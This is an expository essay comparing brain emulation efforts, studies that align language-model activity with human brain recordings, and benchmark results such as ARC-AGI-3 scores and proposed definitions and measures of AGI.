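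The fly simulation seems more successful than the worm simulations partly because its test was narrower. People judge digital worms by whether the whole animal moves convincingly, while Shiu and colleagues tested mainly two circuits in the fly. Researchers have had some success with a similarly narrow aim in zebrafish larvae. The simZFish model, which covers how the larva moves in response to what it sees, can control a swimming robot.

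### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, reports that Eon's chief executive also appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly.

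Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes a much more modest claim. The company connected Shiu's brain model to published models of the fly's visual system and its body, which has 87 joints in the simulation. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, but Eon uses only a few of them, rather like a car's steering wheel and accelerator. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The visual system has little effect on what the fly does. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of an animal's behaviour.

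Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* why realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to the virtual body of a fly. Signals from the fly's joints reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual body walked like a real fly, but only the added network had learned during training. The connections within the worm's nervous system stayed fixed. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's nervous system, though they do not report testing this.

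Their criticism applies most strongly to the way Eon's fly walks. The brain model does help determine when the fly cleans itself or eats, using circuits that Shiu and colleagues had tested in real flies. But the 2024 model could already simulate both responses without a body. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

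A new wiring map could make the link between brain and body more realistic in simulations. In September 2026 the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, made with Google's help. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers can now follow the wiring from the brain towards the muscles instead of relying on a few chosen output neurons.

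Hobbyists quickly connected the map to video games such as Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. One project seemed to play Beat Saber, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, but its maker said it worked on only one track and made little use of vision. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the fly's wiring, the same problem that Brunton and colleagues had identified.

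### The distance to a mouse and a human

Most simulations of the mouse brain have covered only parts of it. One from 2020 included about 52,000 neurons from the visual cortex, and researchers tuned the connections until the activity resembled recordings from living mice. Eon says it wants to emulate a whole mouse brain next, but a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and nobody has a complete map of the mouse brain's wiring.

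Mapping has become much cheaper. Schons estimates that the worm's connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, compared with $214 for the fly and about $100 for zebrafish larvae in 2025. Mouse neurons are larger and more complex, and often still cost about $1,000 each. Multiplying a few possible prices by the number of neurons shows how far they would have to fall:

| Cost per neuron | Fly | Mouse | Human |
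|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $140 million | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | $14,000 | $7 million | $8.6 billion |

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that recent advances could produce the entire connectome for $100 million in about five years. One is expansion microscopy, which uses a swelling gel to enlarge tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its fine structure. Another is protein barcoding, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, which gives each neuron its own combination of proteins so software can identify it without following it from slice to slice. In 2025 Google also released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons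 and leaves far fewer errors for people to correct.

Schons calculates that PATHFINDER could make proofreading 84 times faster. That would cut Wellcome's estimate to between $83 million and $250 million, excluding imaging. The target of $100 million therefore looks optimistic unless barcoding or better software removes most of the remaining manual work. A human connectome would be far harder. The images alone would take up about a billion terabytes, a noticeable fraction of the world's digital storage.

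A team led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University in China simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average. Schons describes a longer run that took about 10 hours to simulate 5 minutes, 120 times slower than real time. The main bottleneck was the speed of the connections between chips.

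The network's size is a poor measure of how closely it resembled a brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that the software updated the neurons every millisecond, which meets Schons's standard for timing. But the wiring was largely guesswork, because the team estimated it from an MRI scan of Feng's own brain, which cannot show single neurons or synapses. The model had fewer than 600 synapses per neuron on average, and Asimov Press puts the true figure at five to ten times as many. The model's firing rate was also more than 40 times Lennie's estimate for the human neocortex. Its activity correlated moderately with scans of Feng's brain, but many different wiring patterns might have produced that correlation.

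A more detailed model would need much more data. A single detailed model neuron can have 50,000 adjustable parameters, so a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would have about 4 × 10¹⁵, thousands of times as many as the largest language models. Nobody knows how to make the recordings needed to set them. Schons expects that, on present trends, recording a whole mouse brain at the level of single neurons is decades away, and thinks it may never be possible in people.

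He hopes that researchers can instead train software to predict a neuron's activity from images of its structure. A 2021 study found that larger synapses in the mouse cortex are stronger, which gives the idea some support. But Schons calls the broader approach speculative, and neuromodulators would be particularly hard to predict from a still image.

### Why the two routes cannot yet be compared

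No brain emulation is anywhere near good enough to be tested for human-like intelligence. The much greater success of language models so far does not show that their design is better suited to intelligence, because their developers could start with an enormous amount of text that people had already written, while brain modellers have to collect their data neuron by neuron. Detailed simulation might still work if that data became available.

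Even a successful emulation would not show which of its details were necessary, but researchers can already test individual details in Shiu's model of the fly brain. They could add neuropeptides, realistic neuron shapes or a normal level of background activity, one at a time, and measure how much each addition improved the model's predictions.

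## Comparisons of language models with recordings from human brains

Researchers can compare the activity inside a language model with recordings from people's brains. A close match might mean that the model had learned some of the brain's algorithms by training on text, without anyone copying the brain's anatomy.

### How researchers measure brain alignment

In a typical experiment, people read short passages in an MRI scanner, which records activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers give a language model the same sentences and record the activity of the units in one of its layers. They then fit a linear map, which predicts a voxel's activity $b$ from a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units, $m_1$ to $m_k$:

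$$\hat{b} = w_0 + w_1m_1 + w_2m_2 + \dots + w_km_k$$

They choose the weights using some of the sentences and test the map on the rest. The better the map predicts the recordings for these held-out sentences, the higher the model's brain alignment.

Brain recordings are noisy, so no model could predict them perfectly. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by comparing a model's predictions of a person's recordings with predictions made from other people's recordings. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the person's recordings and those made from other people's recordings have a correlation of 0.4, the model scores 50%.

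A map can predict held-out sentences well for uninteresting reasons. Suppose a voxel becomes more active the more words a person reads, whatever they mean. Suppose also that one unit in the model adds 0.5 to its total for every word:

| Sentence | Words | Model unit | Voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds sing. | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The old dog slept. | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| My brother lost his keys on the train. | 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
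| The judge read the letter aloud. (held out) | 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The first three sentences give the map $\hat{b} = 0.4m$, which predicts exactly 1.2 for the held-out sentence. The alignment is perfect, but the unit would give the same result if the words were in random order or meant nothing.

### The early claim and the re-analyses

Schrimpf and colleagues published the best-known claim of a close match between language models and the brain in 2021. They compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings, as Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) recount in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* The best model, GPT2-XL, was released in 2019 and has about 1.5 billion parameters. It accounted for all the variation in one dataset that was not due to noise. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain, too, may be optimised to predict the next word. Even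 untrained models with random parameters did well, which suggested that the transformer's design was already somewhat brain-like.

Feghhi and colleagues reanalyzed the same three datasets and found that the earlier researchers had shuffled the sentences before holding some out, so the map could be fitted to the second sentence of a passage and tested on the third. This was a problem because brain activity drifts slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built features that encoded only which passage a scan came from and which scans were close in time, with no information about the language. On the main dataset, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

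They then held out whole passages and tested how much of GPT2-XL's success simpler features could explain. They added the features one at a time, for two experiments in which people read 384 and 243 sentences:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's success explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Plus a fixed meaning for each word | 81% | 90% |
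| Plus the sense a word has in its sentence | 86% | 93% |
| Plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For the untrained version of GPT2-XL, sentence length and position explained 98% and 100%. This happened because the units' random outputs average slightly above zero and the researchers added them up over every token, so longer sentences produced larger totals.

In a dataset of recordings from people listening to stories, GPT2-XL predicted the recordings no better than chance when whole stories were held out. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to more models and methods, and found that position and word rate predicted the recordings about as well as trained models did. They add that many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls.

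The re-analyses undermine the claim that GPT2-XL had captured nearly everything measurable in the language areas. The match is still informative, because a word's meaning is not a trivial feature. Both the model and the brain seem to represent what words are about, but the evidence that they combine words in the same way is much weaker. The data may also have been too poor to reveal subtler similarities. GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in the average voxel, and Feghhi and colleagues accept that recordings with far more data per person might show a larger gap between simple and complex features.

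Some alignment between models and brains remains when better methods are used. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, the scores of trained models halved but were still about twice those of untrained models. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found alignment in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, the layers that best matched the brain were not the ones that should match best, according to the study, if prediction explained the alignment. This counts against Schrimpf's interpretation.

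*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports that Tuckute and colleagues used a language model in 2024 to produce sentences that would strongly activate or suppress people's language areas, and that the sentences had those effects. A model that can be used to control brain activity in this way must contain information about what drives that activity, but it could still process sentences differently from the brain.

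Jia (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia compared models with controls such as randomly generated features and the model's own activity shifted in time, and no model passed. But only 35 of 414 comparisons showed even a positive correlation before Jia applied the controls. Because the models barely predicted these recordings, the result may reflect this particular dataset more than language models generally.

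### Why alignment is a poor guide to performance

AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight language models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on about 300 billion tokens. They measured the models' alignment with the brain's language areas at 34 points during training. They also tested the models on grammar, for example by checking whether a model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Other tests covered knowledge of the world and everyday reasoning.

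Alignment with brain recordings hardly changed over the first 128 million tokens of training. It then rose steeply, peaked by about 8 billion tokens, and stayed level or fell after that. Grammar scores levelled off at about the same stage, but scores on knowledge and reasoning kept rising. Larger models were not reliably more aligned when the researchers compared equal numbers of units. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found a similar pattern with another measure. During training, models came to predict activity in one hemisphere better than in the other, and this difference followed progress in grammar more closely than progress in reasoning.

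Alignment levelled off below the limit set by noise, so the models had not become perfect copies of the language areas. More training made them more capable without making them more brain-like. They also became less like human readers in one respect. Early in training, the words a model gave a low probability tended to be the ones that slowed down 180 people reading stories. This relation weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

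If a model's score for predicting brain recordings stays flat while the model learns to reason, the score does not measure how well it reasons. A low score would not show that a model lacks ability either, because the model might solve the same problems in a different way than the brain does. For example, Beyh and colleagues' plain networks did best on a memory task but predicted brain scans no better than chance.

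*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to become worse at predicting brain recordings while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on language tests than comparison models that kept their alignment with the brain. This is good evidence that alignment and language skill are connected, but it doesn't show that a model needs to resemble a brain to reason well. The result also fits AlKhamissi's, because if a model and the brain both represent words and grammar, removing whatever predicts the brain will probably remove some knowledge of words and grammar too.

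### Why similar activity does not imply the same algorithm

*Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model can predict brain activity without using the brain's algorithm. Similarly, a child adding in columns and a chip adding in binary reach the same totals, but the totals alone don't reveal the steps either one took. Transformers that read in one direction, transformers that see the whole sentence at once, and older recurrent networks all predict brain activity, and researchers disagree about which does so best. These networks process text in quite different ways, so they cannot all be using the brain's algorithm.

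The usual test also checks only whether a model's features predict brain activity, not whether brain activity predicts the features. A model with a hundred features can predict a voxel that follows one of them, even if the brain uses none of the other 99. Researchers at York University in Canada therefore reversed the test for models of vision, as WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports. The models predicted the activity of recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons were much worse at predicting many of the models' features. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* adds that the researchers found no such imbalance between one brain and another. The features that did match the brain were also better at predicting people's behaviour. Alignment with the brain may therefore help to show whether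 a model behaves like a person, including in its mistakes, even if it does not show how capable the model is.

Tosato and colleagues suggest intervening in both the brain and the model as a more demanding test. Doctors have long mapped language in the brain by seeing which abilities people lose after an injury and by stimulating small areas with electricity. Researchers can switch off or amplify parts of a language model just as selectively. If corresponding changes had the same effects in both, that would be much better evidence of a shared algorithm than a high correlation is.

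The argument over prediction has grown more urgent because several teams now train networks directly on brain recordings. Teams have invested tens of millions of dollars in this approach. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, predicts MRI responses to images, sound and language. Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 hours of scans, The Transmitter reports. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated such models in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. They discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

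There is good reason to expect predictions of brain activity to improve. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains that large groups of neurons show collective patterns of activity that are similar across individuals. A network can therefore learn from many people's recordings and apply the result to someone new. However, *Breaking the jar*, also in The Transmitter, argues that bodies shape what brains do, so a model needs feedback from a body that moves. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Mariya Toneva, who trains language models to match brain recordings more closely, suggests treating AI models like laboratory animals by changing them deliberately and studying what happens.

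Toneva's proposal seems the most promising, because predicting MRI scans isn't enough to identify the mechanisms behind them. Each measurement is an average over so many neurons that many different mechanisms could produce it. Even a model that predicted every scan perfectly would simulate the brain's measured activity without emulating its causes.

### Language and thought in the brain

Most of these comparisons concern the brain's language network, a set of areas mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers locate it in each person by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. Fedorenko and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that the network specialises in language. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) explains that it responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, watching other people's actions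 or working out what they believe. Other networks handle those tasks.

People with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide stronger evidence than scans do. When the damage is confined to language areas, people can lose most of their ability to speak and understand language but still do mathematics, reason and infer what others are thinking. In 2005, for example, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three people with severe aphasia who had great difficulty with grammar but could still solve sums in which the position of the brackets changes the answer.

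These cases show that an adult can reason without a working language network, but the patients had decades of language before their injuries, so language may still have helped them learn to reason. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that the success of language models makes it more plausible that language contains many of the abstractions people reason with. It also warns that this is only a possibility for people, since they learn many of those abstractions without language.

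In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) apply the same division to AI. They call knowledge of a language's rules and patterns formal competence, and the ability to use language to understand and act in the world functional competence. The sentence "Kim took five coins out of a jar that held three" is grammatical, so it takes functional competence to notice that the numbers don't work.

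Language models could learn to reason even though they resemble the brain's language network, which does not reason. Mahowald and colleagues do not claim that the two correspond exactly, and a language model is not divided in advance into areas with separate jobs, as the brain is. Any of its parameters can come to serve reasoning as well as grammar, because the training text includes sums, arguments and explanations, and later training can reward correct answers. In AlKhamissi's experiment, the same models that learned grammar went on to improve at everyday reasoning.

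*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that GPT2-XL was worst at predicting people's brain responses to stories involving emotions, social situations or common sense about physical objects. When researchers trained it further on those subjects, its predictions improved. The study used only stories, but it suggests that at least part of this weakness came from what the model had learned, not from its design.

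The separation between networks in the brain might be a result of physical limits. In Achterberg's experiment, a penalty on long connections was enough to make units with similar functions cluster. If brains separate language from reasoning mainly to save wiring, a machine may not need the separation, though engineers could build it in if it also makes reasoning more reliable. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposes a system with this separation, in which a language model translates sentences into a formal language for reasoning about probabilities.

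The brain evidence justifies some caution about fluent text. People with good grammar usually have at least ordinary common sense, so listeners tend to infer common sense from good grammar. A language model, however, learns grammar much earlier in training than common sense. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) accept that recent models can do some kinds of reasoning, but report that they can still fail when a problem is changed in small ways that would not trouble a person.

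Even when a model reasons correctly, it may not reason as people do. De Varda and colleagues found that models which write out their reasoning produce more tokens on problems that take people longer, and they saw this as a strong similarity between the models and people. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) reply in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the argument assumes a causal link that a correlation cannot establish. Their objection resembles the one about sentence length, since a problem with more steps will slow down almost any solver, whatever method it uses.

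### The linguists' objection

Some linguists think comparing language models with people is a mistake. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue that human language is a system for building nested structures in the mind, and that strings of words are only its outward form. For example, English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause, so the rule depends on structure rather than on counting words. They argue that language models only calculate probabilities over strings of words.

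Bolhuis and colleagues draw their main evidence from "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on word order alone. One such rule might place "not" after the third word of every sentence. Volunteers in a brain scanner learned rules of this kind as well as rules found in real languages. The two kinds of rule produced different patterns of activity in a network that includes Broca's area, a language region in the left frontal lobe. Bolhuis and colleagues say that children cannot acquire rules based on word order alone as language, whereas language models learn them easily.

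Bolhuis and colleagues were replying to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who defend language models as a tool for linguistics. Futrell, Mahowald and others had trained models on English and on altered versions of it, and the models learned real English better. The researchers concluded that the models' built-in tendencies fit the structure of human language to a meaningful degree. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the models did worst when the words were in random order, which is not a language, and that they learned versions with consistent but unnatural rules almost as well as real English. They also cite two later studies in which models learned backwards English about as well as normal English.

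The linguists have the better case on this narrower question, because models do not seem to share children's strong preference for certain kinds of rule. But being able to learn backwards English does not make a model worse at English. The models in AlKhamissi's experiment learned to handle nested sentences without a built-in rule for nesting. This suggests that a learner with enough text does not need to start with the mental machinery that Bolhuis and colleagues describe, even if children do.

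Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that a language model "may quack like a duck, but isn't one". If they are right, language models differ from people both in how they learn language and in how they process it. Finding out whether a machine could still match what people do with language would require testing how well it uses language.

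## Test results of scaled-up language models

Language models' test results help show how far a system can get without a detailed model of the brain. But a low score can mislead, because the software that connects the model to the test may have caused it. In 2026, language models had some striking failures and successes on one set of computer games.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 simple games, in March 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do the full range of things a person can. The games apply the efficiency-based view of intelligence held by François Chollet, one of the foundation's founders.

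The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a square, and nothing changes until it acts. A model receives a brief message that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to work out what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

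The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a model completes a level in $a$ actions, and $h$ is roughly the median for the people who completed it, then

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people take 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. The run ends if the model takes more than five times as many actions as people do. Later levels also count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people do, would score about 7%.

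At the release in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. The models must have failed most of the opening levels or wasted many moves on them.

The foundation gives the human score as 100%, but a typical person would not solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players. The score therefore means that each game can be solved by some untrained people. The selection also favours games that people find easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report on the project, gives the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test built this way is good at finding gaps in what machines can do, but it is a poor measure of overall ability,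 since someone could just as well collect tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people.

### Why one model has two scores

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each new screen and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness, which relies on features OpenAI designed for its own models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

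ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it kept earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.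 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions.

The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies' models because it treats every model the same. Many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement. The adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

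In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the collection, while ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted. ARC Prize estimates that the energy the players' brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, although the price of running Astra covers much more than electricity. Krakauer and colleagues define intelligence as doing "more with less", so applying their definition would require specifying which resource is being saved.

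### Predictions that failed

Researchers had often taken low scores on these tests as evidence of a limit on what language models could do. In the original ARC-AGI test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when systems that reason at length before answering passed that level. The same survey found that models did far worse on a preview of the interactive games, and concluded that they "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence".

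*ARC Prize 2025* similarly predicted that success in the games would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and the ability to acquire goals. ARC Prize also expected that even a model that could finish the games would need many more actions than people. Astra disproved that within six months of the release. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

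Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where objects were, which control moved which part and what sequence of changes it planned to make. This amounts to a world model, which predicts how a situation will change, including after one's own actions. In a separate trial where Astra could write and run programs, it built a route finder for the maze game, then added rules for combat and the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

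Sceptics could reply that the games were easier than they looked, and ARC Prize partly agrees. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. But if a score of 0.5% was evidence that language models could not explore or form goals, 99.9% is evidence that at least one can, in small worlds with fixed rules.

A better reason for caution is that developers may have trained their models on similar tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that this happened with the earlier puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning mentioned which colour each number stood for, although the instructions had not, so it had evidently seen the format before. A developer can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, have a model solve them and train it on the solutions that pass an automatic check.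 The foundation tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3 by keeping 110 of the games private and making them different from the public ones, but a developer could still invent thousands of games for training. A high score would then be evidence that the model can play new games of a familiar kind, which is a narrower ability than the one Chollet wants to measure.

Astra may no longer hold the record, because developers have released newer models. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a general ranking based on users' blind votes, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The top 10 models were within 26 points of one another. As such scores are usually interpreted, a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on another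 ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Both rankings compare models with one another, so neither measures how close a model's abilities are to a person's.

### Ten abilities

Games test only part of what people can do. To cover more of it, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, defined AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on how people's test results vary together. Most modern intelligence tests draw on it. The list has 10 broad abilities, and each contributes a tenth of the total. The table gives the share of full marks that two of OpenAI's models earned for each one:

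| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

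The tests of storing memories are easy for most people. For example, the model has to summarize the ending of a story it read the day before, or name someone it met that day. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests because its parameters did not change with use and each conversation started afresh.

Other scores of zero have risen. GPT-4 scored 0% for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 scored 70% two years later. GPT-5 still scored zero on one part of that ability, inferring an unstated rule when told only whether each answer was right or wrong. ARC-AGI-3 requires a similar skill, so Astra would probably do better on that part than GPT-5 did. But a model could get a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games and still do no better on the memory tests, because it can forget each game as soon as it ends.

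Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers often hide a model's weakness by relying heavily on one of its strengths. A model with a huge context window can reread weeks of notes instead of remembering them, and a search tool can look up facts that the model cannot reliably recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. That may be true of a long career in one job, but a well-organised file of notes would be enough for some of their own test questions, such as recalling a shopping list.

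### How an average hides a zero

A total of 57% could describe a system that scores 57% on every ability, or one like GPT-5 that gets full marks on two abilities and nothing on another. A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would get 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can hide such gaps and recommend publishing the score for each ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises uneven scores. It uses a family of averages, where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the scores and $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness:

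$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. It is undefined at $p = 0$, so Fourati uses the value it approaches as $p$ nears 0. That value is the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores. If a system scores 90 and 10 on two abilities, its ordinary average is 50, its geometric mean is $\sqrt{90 \times 10} = 30$, and its result at $p = -1$ is 18. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 at all three values of $p$.

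Fourati's measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. He worked from slightly different scores for GPT-5, which add up to 58%. The last two rows of this table apply the same method to imaginary systems:

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |
| 57% for every ability | 57% | 57% | 57% |
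| 100% for nine abilities, zero for one | 90% | 25% | 38% |

GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%, because a single zero score makes the whole mean zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing each zero with 0.0001%. Replacing each with 1% would give about 39%. His overall measure is less sensitive to this choice, and would fall only from 24% to about 22% if he kept the zeros.

A single weakness can also sharply lower the geometric mean. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for storing memories, its ordinary average would have risen by only 3 points, to 61%, but its geometric mean would have risen to about 55%. A small improvement in hearing would raise the ordinary average just as much, but someone who cares about balance would work on memory first.

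Versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025. Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer to those scores than 58% is. This support is weak because percentages on different tests have no common scale. The case for a strict measure rests on whether the abilities depend on one another. Being unable to retain anything is a serious problem in a job that lasts months, however good the worker is at mathematics, but it hardly matters for a question that takes five minutes.

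Fourati also applied the formula to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, using their results on 17 standard tests. Models with similar ordinary averages again differed sharply on the stricter measure. But those tests covered subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and Fourati accepts that a full assessment would also need to test whether models can form memories and learn continually.

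### Whether tests of people suit machines

Psychologists developed these tests for people, and some of the assumptions behind them may not hold for machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can indicate a wide range of abilities. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in this way. A person who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly remember an instruction from yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory.

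Vocabulary is a fairly good indicator of intelligence among people who grew up hearing similar amounts of language, because those who learn more from it know more words. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its large vocabulary is weak evidence of how well it learns. If a model's training data included the test questions, its score is even weaker evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to check for this problem.

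The choice and weighting of abilities are also debatable. Speed counts for as much as reasoning, and the list leaves out control of the body. Counting memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and their examples are tied to English.

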